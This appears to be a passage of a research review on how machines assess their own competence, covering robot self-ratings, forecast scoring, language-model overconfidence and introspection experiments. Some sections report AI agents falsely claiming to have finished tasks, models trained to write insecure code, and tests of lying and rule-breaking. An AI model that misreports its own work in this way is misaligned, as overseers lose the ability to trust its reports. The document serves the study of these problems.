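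- whether the machine has understood what the user wants
- whether its model of the world fits what it observes
- whether its planner is good enough for the task
- whether the likely outcomes are acceptable
- what its past experience suggests

Israelsen and colleagues give detailed methods for calculating only two of these, the quality of the planner and the likely outcomes. To assess outcomes, the truck simulates the delivery many times and compares the results with a threshold that the user sets. Let *G* be the average amount by which results exceed the threshold, counting a shortfall as zero, and let *L* be the average shortfall, counting an excess as zero. In the simplest version,

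confidence = (*G* − *L*) / (*G* + *L*)

This confidence ranges from −1 to 1. If half the runs end 25 points above the threshold and half end 5 points below it, *G* is 12.5, *L* is 2.5 and the confidence is 0.67. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) describes robots that turn such figures into words, with 0.67 counting as "good" confidence. But a robot with these results would miss its threshold half the time. The Brier score is for probabilities, so a tester would have to score the simulated chance of reaching the threshold, which is 0.5 here.

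The cause of a low rating can also be unclear. In one example, the truck's outcome rating was −1 on a map with several escape routes, because its planner had stopped before finding a good plan. An impossible map would have produced the same rating. Israelsen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the planner's quality alongside the outcome rating. They also warn that both ratings rely largely on the truck's own model of the task, so an error in that model can make the truck overconfident.

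### Changing the system

When researchers shortened a walking robot's leg, they could check whether its self-model shortened the leg too. Israelsen and colleagues did something similar with the truck's planner, which searches a set number of moves ahead. They rated planners of different depths against a trusted one, on a scale from 0 to 2 where 1 means as good as the trusted planner.

On a map with 13 intersections, the trusted planner looked nine moves ahead. Planners that looked six to ten moves ahead got ratings close to 1, while those that looked one to three ahead did much worse. On a map with 45 intersections, the trusted planner looked 25 moves ahead, and only the planners that looked 22 and 28 ahead came close to it. The ratings reflected the fact that a depth adequate for the small map was inadequate for the large one.

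They also showed that, on the large map, the planner that looked one move ahead scored 0.83, better than those that looked 4 to 19 moves ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the deeper planners looked far enough ahead to hesitate but not far enough to find a good route, so they lost points for loitering. A self-model that equated more searching with more competence would have got this wrong.

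However, these ratings came from simulated runs of each planner, so they were almost certain to reflect the change. The test is harder when the machine has to detect the change itself, as the damaged robot did.

This kind of test is good at exposing a self-model that only repeats what is true of similar machines. The factory's figure of 0.95, for example, would stay the same however worn the wheels became. The tester should also include repairs and changes that make no difference, such as a coat of paint, because a robot that lost confidence after every change would pass a test that included only damage. Passing doesn't show that the self-model will follow kinds of change that the tester left out.

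### Comparing the machine with an outside observer

A machine can forecast its own performance accurately without special self-knowledge. Somebody who had watched the delivery robot on the ramp a hundred times could predict its success rate as well as the robot could. To test for privileged access, researchers can give an outside predictor the same record of tasks and results, and see whether the machine's own forecasts are better. The outsider has to be equally good at forecasting, or the machine might do better just because it is the more capable forecaster. If the two do equally well, the test provides no evidence of privileged access, but the self-model may still be useful because the robot has it available when it needs to decide.

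*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* includes a comparison that comes fairly close. Its self-model first finds the parts of a camera image where the robot is likely to misjudge depth, then uses them to predict navigation failures. The paper compares this with a network that predicts failures directly from the whole image. Both did about equally well in familiar surroundings, but the self-model did much better in new ones. This shows that it helps to learn about perception errors first, but it doesn't show privileged access, because an outsider with the same camera images and training data could also build the part that finds the errors. Researchers have tried more direct comparisons on language models.

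A more practical test is whether a machine's self-assessment helps the people supervising it. Israelsen and colleagues describe a study in which 255 people looked at maps and decided whether to approve each delivery by a doughnut truck. Those who saw ratings of both the outcomes and the planner completed more deliveries on average than the other groups. A related study that also compared genuine reports with random ones had similar findings, so the benefit probably came from the content of the reports. But the truck may simply have been better than people at working out routes, without having any information about itself that they couldn't get.

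### Removing the self-model

Researchers can test whether a self-model helps a machine achieve its goals by running the same machine without it. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* compares a planner that uses the perception-based self-model with one that has no model of competence and one that counts past failures on each route segment, as the STRANDS robots did.

| Setting | Tasks | Completed with perception-based model | Completed with failure counts |
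|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot in a maze | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Real robot on one floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Simulated car in a city | 100 | 97% | 83% |

The published figures imply that the simulated robot failed 78 times with no model of its competence, 17 times with failure counts and 3 times with the perception-based model. Failure counts prevented most failures, but with them the robot had to fail on a segment before it could learn to avoid it. The perception-based model's routes took about as long as those of a planner that was given the true failure rates in advance, on tasks that both completed.

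In *iAm.md*, Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026) tried removing a written self-description. A language-model agent had to write a program that made a simulated robot pick up a drink can and put it on a sofa. In one condition, the agent could read a file about the robot's joints, gripper, controllers and software. The file also listed what was unknown. For example, no sensor could confirm that the robot was still holding an object.

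With the file, the agent had a working program after 50.4 minutes, and 4 of its 10 attempts to grasp the can succeeded. Without it, the agent failed all 19 attempts and ran out of time at 110 minutes, having spent part of that time discovering the gripper's limits by trial and error. The difference is large, but Guarino and colleagues ran each condition only once. The file also came from the robot's technical data rather than its experience, so the experiment shows the value of having the information more than the value of learning it. Giving the agent a file about a different robot would have shown how much the details of this robot mattered.

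A removal test is the only one of the four tests that directly measures how much the self-model helps the machine achieve its goals. It can't establish that the self-model is accurate, because a model that always underestimated a robot's abilities might reduce accidents just by making the robot cautious. AERA's meta-control still lacks a removal test.

### Learning when to ask for help

*Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) defines competence as the best level of independence for a situation, given the human help available. A car might drive alone, drive while a person is ready to override it, or hand over control. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) explains how the system updates its model of its own proficiency through experience. It learns to predict how the person will respond to its actions and uses those predictions to plan.

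Basich and colleagues tested this in simulation against a car that planned without a competence model and that a person overrode when necessary. On a fixed route, the competence model clearly lowered the average cost of the trip after fewer than 40 responses from the person. With the model, the car avoided areas with many pedestrians or blocked views, where it would have needed a lot of help. Without the model, the number of times the person had to respond grew at a steady rate over 100 trips.

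This self-model is correct if it matches the person's judgement. One simulated passenger didn't trust the car in bad weather and took control when it tried to overtake, even though the weather had no effect on the car in the simulation. The car learned what the passenger would allow, which was less than it could do. Basich and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a person may know about dangers that the car can't detect, such as black ice. But agreement with the person shows only that the car has learned what it is allowed to do. Testing whether it has also learned what it can do would require a separate record of what happens when it drives alone.

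Correct feedback can also seem random if a machine's model leaves out the relevant difference. If a robot can push doors open but can't pull them, and its model has only one category for doors, a person's approvals and refusals will seem inconsistent. Basich and colleagues let the system add features that help explain the feedback. In a simulated overtaking task, a car using this method chose the right level of independence in all or nearly all the situations it met, after fewer than 50 responses.

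### Tasks the machine declines

A machine that acts on its self-model also affects which of its forecasts can be scored. Suppose the delivery robot considers using the ramp on 100 trips. It forecasts a 0.9 chance of success for 60 of them, tries those and succeeds 54 times. For the other 40 it forecasts 0.2 and takes the safe route. The 54 successes match the 0.9 forecast exactly, but they are no evidence about the 0.2 forecast. The robot's record would be the same even if it would have succeeded on 32 of the 40 trips where it avoided the ramp.

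Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains that a bank finds out whether somebody repays a loan only if it makes the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have returned for trial. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail here. For instance, giving more weight to similar cases with known outcomes doesn't help if the robot declined every similar case.

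The most reliable remedy is to attempt a random sample of the tasks that the machine would decline. The sample must be random because the robot would probably choose the most promising tasks. If the true success rate on the 40 trips is 0.2, each ramp attempt takes 22 minutes longer on average than the safe route, so ten attempts add 3 hours and 40 minutes. Even then the estimate is rough, because two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. When failure could injure somebody, even one attempt may be too dangerous. Basich and colleagues restrict how their car tries out more independence, which slows learning. In the overtaking task, the car never learned the right level of independence for situations it hadn't visited.

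Expert judgement is safer but less reliable. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with patients whose potential for recovery is unknown because of a treatment decision. It evaluates predictions for these patients against experts' opinions of what would have happened, and other predictions against the known outcomes. An engineer could similarly estimate whether the robot would have made it over the ramp. The test would then measure agreement with the engineer, who might make the same mistake about wet surfaces as the robot.

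### Evidence that goes out of date

Learning changes the machine, so a good score for last month's version may not apply to this month's. Basich and colleagues expect a person's feedback to stabilize as long as the system's underlying capabilities stay fixed, but a machine that learns on the job is supposed to improve those capabilities.

Testers could count only recent results, but this would leave less evidence. They could instead freeze each new version and give it a fixed set of tasks. The results would be cleaner, but the machine would have to stop learning, and perhaps stop working, during the tests.

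A robot can also watch for signs that its self-assessment is out of date. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a method in which the robot simulates its task in advance and stores the predictions. If an observation during the task is too surprising given those predictions, the robot recalculates its chances of success and reports them to an operator. This takes less computing power than constant reassessment, but the designers have to set the threshold for surprise. A low threshold will often make the robot recalculate needlessly, while a high one may cause it to miss gradual wear. Recalculating is also little use if the robot still uses a model in which its wheels are new.

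Cao et al. (2023) have the robot check the assumptions behind its decision-making programs and combine the results with past experience to estimate its chance of success. A robot that checked for wheel slip could lower its estimate before it failed on the ramp. They tested the method on two simulated robots and a real one that arranged blocks on a table. Israelsen and colleagues object that a sophisticated system relies on a vast number of assumptions, so checking them all could take more computing than the original task. Designers also can't be sure in advance which assumptions will matter.

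The delivery robot's estimate for the ramp became outdated because the robot avoided the ramp, and an estimate for a part can become outdated in the same way if a robot stops using the part. *Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations* (2026) describes a robot that builds with bricks and uses its logs to estimate how often each step fails. When a brick seems worn, the robot's developers can have it use another one, but they still make this change by hand.

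### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect how much effort the machine makes. Suppose a robot is about to lift a fragile parcel. If it forecasts a chance of success below 0.5, it slows down and succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it works at normal speed and succeeds 40% of the time. No forecast can be right, because a forecast of 0.4 makes the true chance 0.9, and a forecast of 0.9 makes it 0.4. The forecast of 0.4 would get a poor Brier score even though it led the robot to slow down and save parcels.

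The effect can also make a bad forecast look good. If the robot spends little time planning tasks it expects to fail, a low forecast might reduce its chance of success to 0.2, while a high one might raise it to 0.8. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 would both be perfectly calibrated, but the owner would much prefer a robot that forecast 0.8. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this kind of feedback together with the problem of declined tasks. In its setting, the model affects which cases come up, and outcomes are visible only for the cases the model accepts.

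The tester can record the machine's forecast but withhold it from the part that decides how to act, so that the forecast can't affect the outcome it predicts. Israelsen and colleagues report that a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, asked for ways to validate self-assessments in machines that didn't use them to improve their performance. The machine can't benefit from its forecasts during such a test, and the results may not apply once it starts using them again.

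Alternatively, the robot could make a separate forecast for each way of doing the task, such as a 0.4 chance of success at normal speed and 0.9 when it slows down. Both forecasts can be right, but each attempt tests only one. If the robot always slows down for fragile parcels, the forecast for normal speed is never tested. The tester would have to choose the speed at random on some trips and accept that a few more parcels will break.

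## How well do language models know themselves?

A language model will answer fluently when asked how good it is at something, but a fluent answer is not evidence of self-knowledge. The model learned from text in which people and AI systems describe themselves, so it may only be repeating the usual description.

A user could ask the agent that adds up their taxi spending to forecast how likely it is to get the total right. They could also ask whether it would admit that a record was missing, which is a question about its dispositions, or what it is processing at that moment, which is about its internal state. A model may answer one of these questions well and the others badly.

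### Forecasting success before starting

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), an early study, covered factual questions. According to *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026), the earlier study introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know", and showed that models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. Agents have a harder time forecasting their success because it may depend on dozens of steps.

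Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning to prevent them from solving a task before giving their estimate. Every model was overconfident. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

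Most of the models still tended to give higher forecasts for tasks they solved than for tasks they failed. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. AUROC ignores how high the forecasts are overall. A model that forecast 98% for every task it solved and 97% for every task it failed would score 1, even though its forecasts for the failures were far too high.

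In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row. If the model accepted a contract, it earned $1 for solving the task and lost $1 for failing. It could also see how its earlier contracts had turned out. Each model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn it nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per offer.

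Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 accepted about as many as before, and its profits stayed near zero. Sonnet had started to use its estimates of which tasks it could solve when choosing offers, though it was no better than before at telling the tasks apart. For example, suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks it rates in the top half and 40% of the others. It makes nothing if it accepts them all, but 10 cents per offer if it accepts only the top half.

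All the models remained overconfident after nine contracts. Their decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, so the poor decisions came mainly from the forecasts.

### Do forecasts improve during a task?

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models get better at forecasting their own success as they read code and try fixes. They ran ten models on 499 real software problems and asked for a new forecast after every action. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on problems they went on to solve, but then slowly gained it on the others too. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the rest.

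In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues reported a similar test of newer models on 100 harder software problems. A second copy of each model read the work so far and made the forecast. The table shows average forecasts in percent.

| Model | Actual success | A quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 |
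| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 |

Here the forecasts fell during the work and rose again when the copy saw a finished solution. Halfway through, Claude's average forecast was only ten points too high, but this is weak evidence of growing self-knowledge. Its AUROC at that point was 0.52, close to guessing, and its confidence fell slightly more on problems it went on to solve than on those it failed.

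Seeing the finished solutions did not help much either. AUROC was 0.51 to 0.58 when the copy reviewed the finished work, and 0.53 to 0.64 when it had seen only the problem. The test used 100 problems, so the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the copy from how hard the problem was.

Telling the copy to look for bugs reduced the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, this instruction lowered the forecasts for successes and failures by about the same amount. Rescaling the original forecasts with a formula reduced the error to 0.01. An owner who keeps a record of results can therefore correct this kind of overconfidence without further input from the model, but rescaling can't show which solutions are wrong.

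In one study, agents that search the web for answers judged their success much better at the last step than halfway through. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, on three sets of difficult research questions. Halfway through, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but they succeeded only 31% of the time. None of the uncertainty measures tested, including stated confidence, had an average AUROC above 0.60 at that point. At the last step, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.85. Average confidence was still 65%, so the agents remained overconfident even when they could tell good answers from bad ones.

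Li and colleagues attribute the weak early forecasts to changes of direction. On one set of questions, 87% of the runs changed direction at least once, and the average was 8.5 changes per run. In one run, an agent looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador was 70% confident in its first search. It then dropped that approach, searched for a Nobel laureate the man had taught, and found him only when it combined the two clues.

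On command-line tasks, where wrong turns are harder to undo, halfway forecasts were better, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. Final forecasts on those tasks scored 0.79 to 0.87, much higher than in Kaddour and colleagues' reviews. This may be because these agents judged their own work as they did it, while Kaddour and colleagues used a fresh copy of the model, but the models and tasks also differed.

For web research, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish, then starting again if its confidence is low. With a similar number of steps, this gave more correct answers than making the agent stop and reconsider partway through.

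Waiting for the agent's verdict is risky if the agent claims success whatever happens. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that agents wrongly claimed to have finished in 45–48% of their failures in some test domains, but only 3% in another. Other language models were poor at spotting these false claims. A simple program based on word frequencies did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on the same benchmark.

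Newer models aren't always better at recognising when not to answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was about the same.

### Hard tasks and bad attempts

An agent can get a good AUROC just by knowing which tasks are hard, and an outsider can often know that too. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a program that predicted an agent's success on software problems with an AUROC of 0.841, using only the properties of each problem.

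Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separates the two kinds of knowledge by having an agent attempt the same task several times. If its confidence is higher in the attempts that succeed, it must know something about the attempt as well as the task. The agent was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, doing simulated household tasks. At each step it stated its confidence *c* that the attempt would succeed, and training rewarded it according to

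reward = 1 − (*c* − outcome)²

This reward is based on the Brier score. Training also included a small bonus to stop the agent from always stating the same confidence or going to extremes. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. From its first step, it could recognise many of the tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

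Even the better forecasts may rest on simple cues. In recordings from three simulated environments, training raised the agent's AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a formula that used only the number of steps the agent had taken and the amount it had written beat the trained agent in two of the three. Long attempts often fail, so an outside observer could use the step count to predict failure.

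Knowing that a task is hard may be enough for an agent to decide whether to start it. The agent needs a different kind of knowledge to notice when its own work has gone wrong, and there is much less evidence that models have this knowledge.

### Predicting their own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict properties of its own responses, and trained a second on records of the first one's behaviour. They then compared the two models' predictions about the first model.

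As an invented example, suppose two models predict whether the first would choose the safe or the risky option in new dilemmas. The first is right 70% of the time and the second 60%. Because both learned from the same records, the ten-point gap would be evidence of privileged access. Binder and colleagues found that models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out a weakness in testing for introspection by comparing how well a model predicts itself with how well another model predicts it. Models trained on different data may differ in ways that make one better at predicting itself, without any introspection. A model might also predict its choice in a dilemma by working through the dilemma as usual and reporting the result. That would give it an advantage over other models, but it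 would be closer to repeating the task than to self-knowledge.

Later results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of an answer helps predict what it will do in other cases. The model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the design of *Looking Inward* with two eight-billion-parameter models, each trained to predict how changes to a prompt would alter its own answers or the other's. The other model predicted these effects as well as the model itself did.

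### Describing tendencies learned in training

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in certain ways without describing the behaviour to them. They trained some models to write insecure code and others to make risky decisions, according to *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). The models could then describe these tendencies without being shown examples in the prompt. For instance, a model might report that it writes insecure code.

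This result is stronger than it may seem, because the usual description of an AI assistant would be wrong for such a model. But *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls the ability unreliable in models that have not been trained to describe themselves.

Work summarised in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) suggests how this may happen. Narrow training of this kind can act like a constant push in one direction on the network's internal activity, which would affect everything the model writes, including its answers about itself. This would also explain why self-descriptions get worse when a behaviour appears only after a particular trigger, since the push is then absent most of the time.

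Ordinary tendencies are less uniform. A model may give in to a user who wrongly disputes its answer to a law question, but hold firm on a chemistry question. In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models can predict such differences. They used nine sets of tests to measure behaviours including giving in to pressure, lying and breaking rules, and asked each model to predict how often it would show them. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

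The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| What the model saw | Predictions about itself | Predictions about AI agents in general | Other models' predictions about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

A model's predictions about itself matched its behaviour no better than its predictions about AI agents in general did. Other models' predictions about themselves matched its behaviour at least as well. The average measured behaviour of the other models was a better guide than any of these predictions, with a correlation of 0.53.

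Models have little chance to show self-knowledge when they all behave alike. They differed most on two tests in which agents had to follow a policy. With the exact questions, models' predictions about themselves scored higher on these tests than predictions about AI agents in general (0.11 against −0.09 on one, 0.22 against 0.02 on the other). But other models' predictions about themselves scored 0.24 and 0.21, so even this advantage is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The agents also saw only the opening of each long task, which made any forecast difficult.

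The word "you" changed the answers in one respect. Given only a description, models predicted that their own rates of harmful behaviour would be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at describing themselves, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so a model could end up describing how it used to behave. A machine that learns on the job by updating its weights would face the same problem each time it learned something about itself.

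### Noticing a planted concept

Nobody can check a model's report of its internal state without knowing what the state is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, work that Anthropic first released in 2025, gets around this by creating the state. The method has four steps:

1. Record the network's activity just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activity for other words. The remaining pattern represents bread.
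2. Tell the model that researchers may inject a "thought" into its processing.
3. Add the bread pattern to the network's activity while asking whether the model detects such a thought and, if so, what it is about.
4. Count a success only if the model says that it notices something before it mentions bread, and then names the right concept.

The order matters because the added pattern makes the model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it notices the pattern. A model that wrote the word first and then reported noticing the pattern could be basing its report on its own output.

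Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best settings. In 100 trials with no pattern added, Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms, so their true false-alarm rate was probably below 3%. When Lindsey added the patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, the model didn't say yes more often, so the patterns weren't just biasing it toward yes.

Most attempts failed. In one of the stranger failures, a model with "ocean" added denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. Lindsey also warns that models may make up the details of their reports, such as how a thought "feels".

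Another experiment tested whether a model uses such information without being told to look for it. The researchers put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident. When they also added the activity pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier processing, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. It seems to have checked the word against its earlier internal state.

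Researchers repeated the main experiment on models with public weights. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found the effect in Qwen-32B and two larger models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B in more detail.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Noticed a planted concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before training as an assistant | 40–42% | 42% |
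| After training as an assistant | 11% | 0% |
| After weakening its tendency to refuse requests | 64% | 7% |

The first version did not detect concepts, since it answered yes equally often with and without one. Another model, OLMo, gained the ability when it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The last row suggests that assistant training also teaches models to deny having internal states, which hides some of what they can detect. Even then, Gemma detected and correctly named the concept in only 24% of trials.

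Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models can detect that something is wrong without reliably knowing what, so detecting a problem and identifying it may be separate abilities.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think the models may not even know that the problem is inside them. In Lindsey's experiment, "something was injected" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. So Singh and colleagues added trials without an injection, in which an unusual prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the original test, often reported these as injections. The two models still couldn't tell the cases apart when they were allowed to answer that the prompt was responsible. Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's Claude models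 this way.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, November 2026) examines how difficult it is for a model to detect a disturbance in its own activity. The researchers had OLMo 3 32B read nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activity during one of them, and then asked it which one. At the best setting, it was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 37.7% when they disturbed a later layer of the network.

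The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify the disturbed sentence from the network's activity just before it answered. The classifier was right 99.1% of the time, and it scored 37.2% even on an untrained network with random weights. The disturbance therefore leaves an obvious trace, and a model that can detect it may be unable to report anything subtler about its own processing.

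Nobody injects concepts into a model during ordinary work, so the results of injection experiments matter more if the same mechanisms also report ordinary states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) provides some evidence that they do, since parts of the network that help to report artificial disturbances also helped to report signals that arose naturally.

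### The dispute over privileged access

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A correct self-report is therefore not enough to show introspection.

Song and colleagues' main example is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. A model can estimate its temperature from how wild or predictable the text it has just written seems. Another model can make the same estimate from the same text, so the ability isn't evidence of introspection. Song and colleagues also found that models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) contrasts estimating temperature from text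 with feeling hunger, which people can do without watching themselves eat.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) defend a less demanding definition, under which a self-report counts as introspection if it gives insight into the model's workings and is based on its internal activity at the time. They note that some philosophers give less weight to privileged access even in people. This definition suits anyone who mainly wants accurate reports, but it would also include cases where the model has no better access to its own workings than its readers do.

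Planted concepts seem to meet the stricter standard, because the text stays the same and gives an outsider who sees only the text no evidence of the concept. Lederman and Mahowald, who both worked on the temperature paper, accept that Lindsey's experiment demonstrates privileged access.

This changes if the outsider may look inside the network. Rubin and colleagues' classifier was much simpler than the model and more accurate, but it needed 288 labelled examples in each round of training, while the model answered without any. Whether OLMo has privileged access to the disturbed sentence therefore depends on what the outsider may see and whether its need for training counts against it. The model may well be the only source of this information for a user in a chat window, but its developers may get more accurate answers from a classifier.

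Singh and colleagues accept that introspection requires privileged access but deny that such access is sufficient. A model uses its internal states when it labels a film review as positive, but nobody would call that introspection. Likewise, a program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside it passed a threshold would be right every time but have no self-knowledge. In their view, introspection in the strong sense requires the model to represent its own states *as* states, and accuracy alone can't show that it does.

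This would be very hard to settle in a person, but researchers can inspect a network directly. Macar and colleagues traced Gemma's detection of disturbances to two groups of components. One group normally pushes the model to answer that it has noticed nothing. The other responds to many kinds of disturbance and switches the first group off. Singh and colleagues regard this finding as a first step towards the evidence they want, but a simple device such as a smoke alarm could have a similar circuit.

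## Can a machine fully know and trust itself?

Experiments can measure how much a particular machine knows about itself, while mathematical results can cover whole classes of machines, including ones nobody has built. Some of these results suggest that every capable agent must have a model of its surroundings. Others show limits on what a machine can know or prove about itself.

### The good regulator theorem

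A regulator is anything that keeps outcomes steady despite disturbances, such as a thermostat or an airport control tower. Engineers often build a model of a system before they design its regulator. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that this is necessary and not just convenient. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes:

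entropy = −sum of *p*(outcome) × log *p*(outcome)

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as outcomes become more varied. The best regulators produce outcomes with the lowest entropy. According to the theorem, the simplest of these regulators always responds to a given state of the system with the same action.

To see why, suppose a thermostat in a cold room sometimes turns the heating on and sometimes leaves it off, so the room is warm on some days and cold on others. Making the more common outcome even more common would lower the entropy, so this thermostat can't be one of the best. If both actions led to the same outcome, switching between them would be needlessly complicated. So in the simplest of the best regulators, the action depends only on the state.

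Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions correspond to the system's states. They conclude that a brain must form models of its environment as it learns if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently. They acknowledge that other regulators could do equally well without being models, but would be more complicated than necessary.

Critics object that this sense of "model" is very weak. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the regulator could respond to every state with the same action. A lamp that is always on keeps a windowless corridor evenly lit, so it would count as a model of whatever happens there. Low entropy also doesn't make an outcome good, so a delivery robot that got stuck on every trip would be a perfect regulator. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that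 the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to infer. *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

Wentworth also describes conditions under which a regulator does need an internal model. Information arrives in two stages, and the regulator has to store what it needs from the first stage as compactly as possible. The second stage determines which of many tasks the regulator faces, and it must then choose the best action.

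Suppose the delivery robot checks the ramp for moisture in the morning and estimates its probability of getting over. If a failure always causes a 40-minute delay, the robot only has to remember whether the probability is above or below the break-even point of 0.75. But if it learns only at noon how long the delay would be that day, it can't know the break-even point in the morning. That point is 0.5 for a 20-minute delay and 0.9 for a 100-minute delay. To choose correctly for any delay, the robot has to remember the probability itself.

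*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) repairs the theorem in a different way. It proves that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from its sensors. These beliefs may be trivial, as they would be for the lamp, and another observer might attribute different ones to the same system. This version applies very widely, but it doesn't show that the regulator contains anything an engineer would recognise as a model.

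### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see the current state, and that it can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the probability of an action leading from one state to another stays fixed. For every goal made up of at most *n* sub-goals in sequence, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

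When a goal offers alternatives, the agent's choice between them reveals what it expects. Suppose the delivery robot's goal is either to press a green button and then get over the ramp at most *k* times in ten attempts, or to press a red button and then get over it more than *k* times. The robot can't influence the result of an attempt, so it should press the button for the more likely result. If its true success rate is 0.6, the chances are as follows.

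| *k* | Green: at most *k* successes | Red: more than *k* successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 63% | Red |
| 6 | 62% | 38% | Green |

Anyone who sees the robot switch from red to green at six can infer, without looking inside it, that its success rate is about six in ten. This works even if the robot isn't perfect. If δ is 0.1, it still has to choose the better button in both rows, because the other button offers less than 90% of the better one's chance.

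Using choices like these, Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour determines every transition probability *P* in the environment to within

error ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

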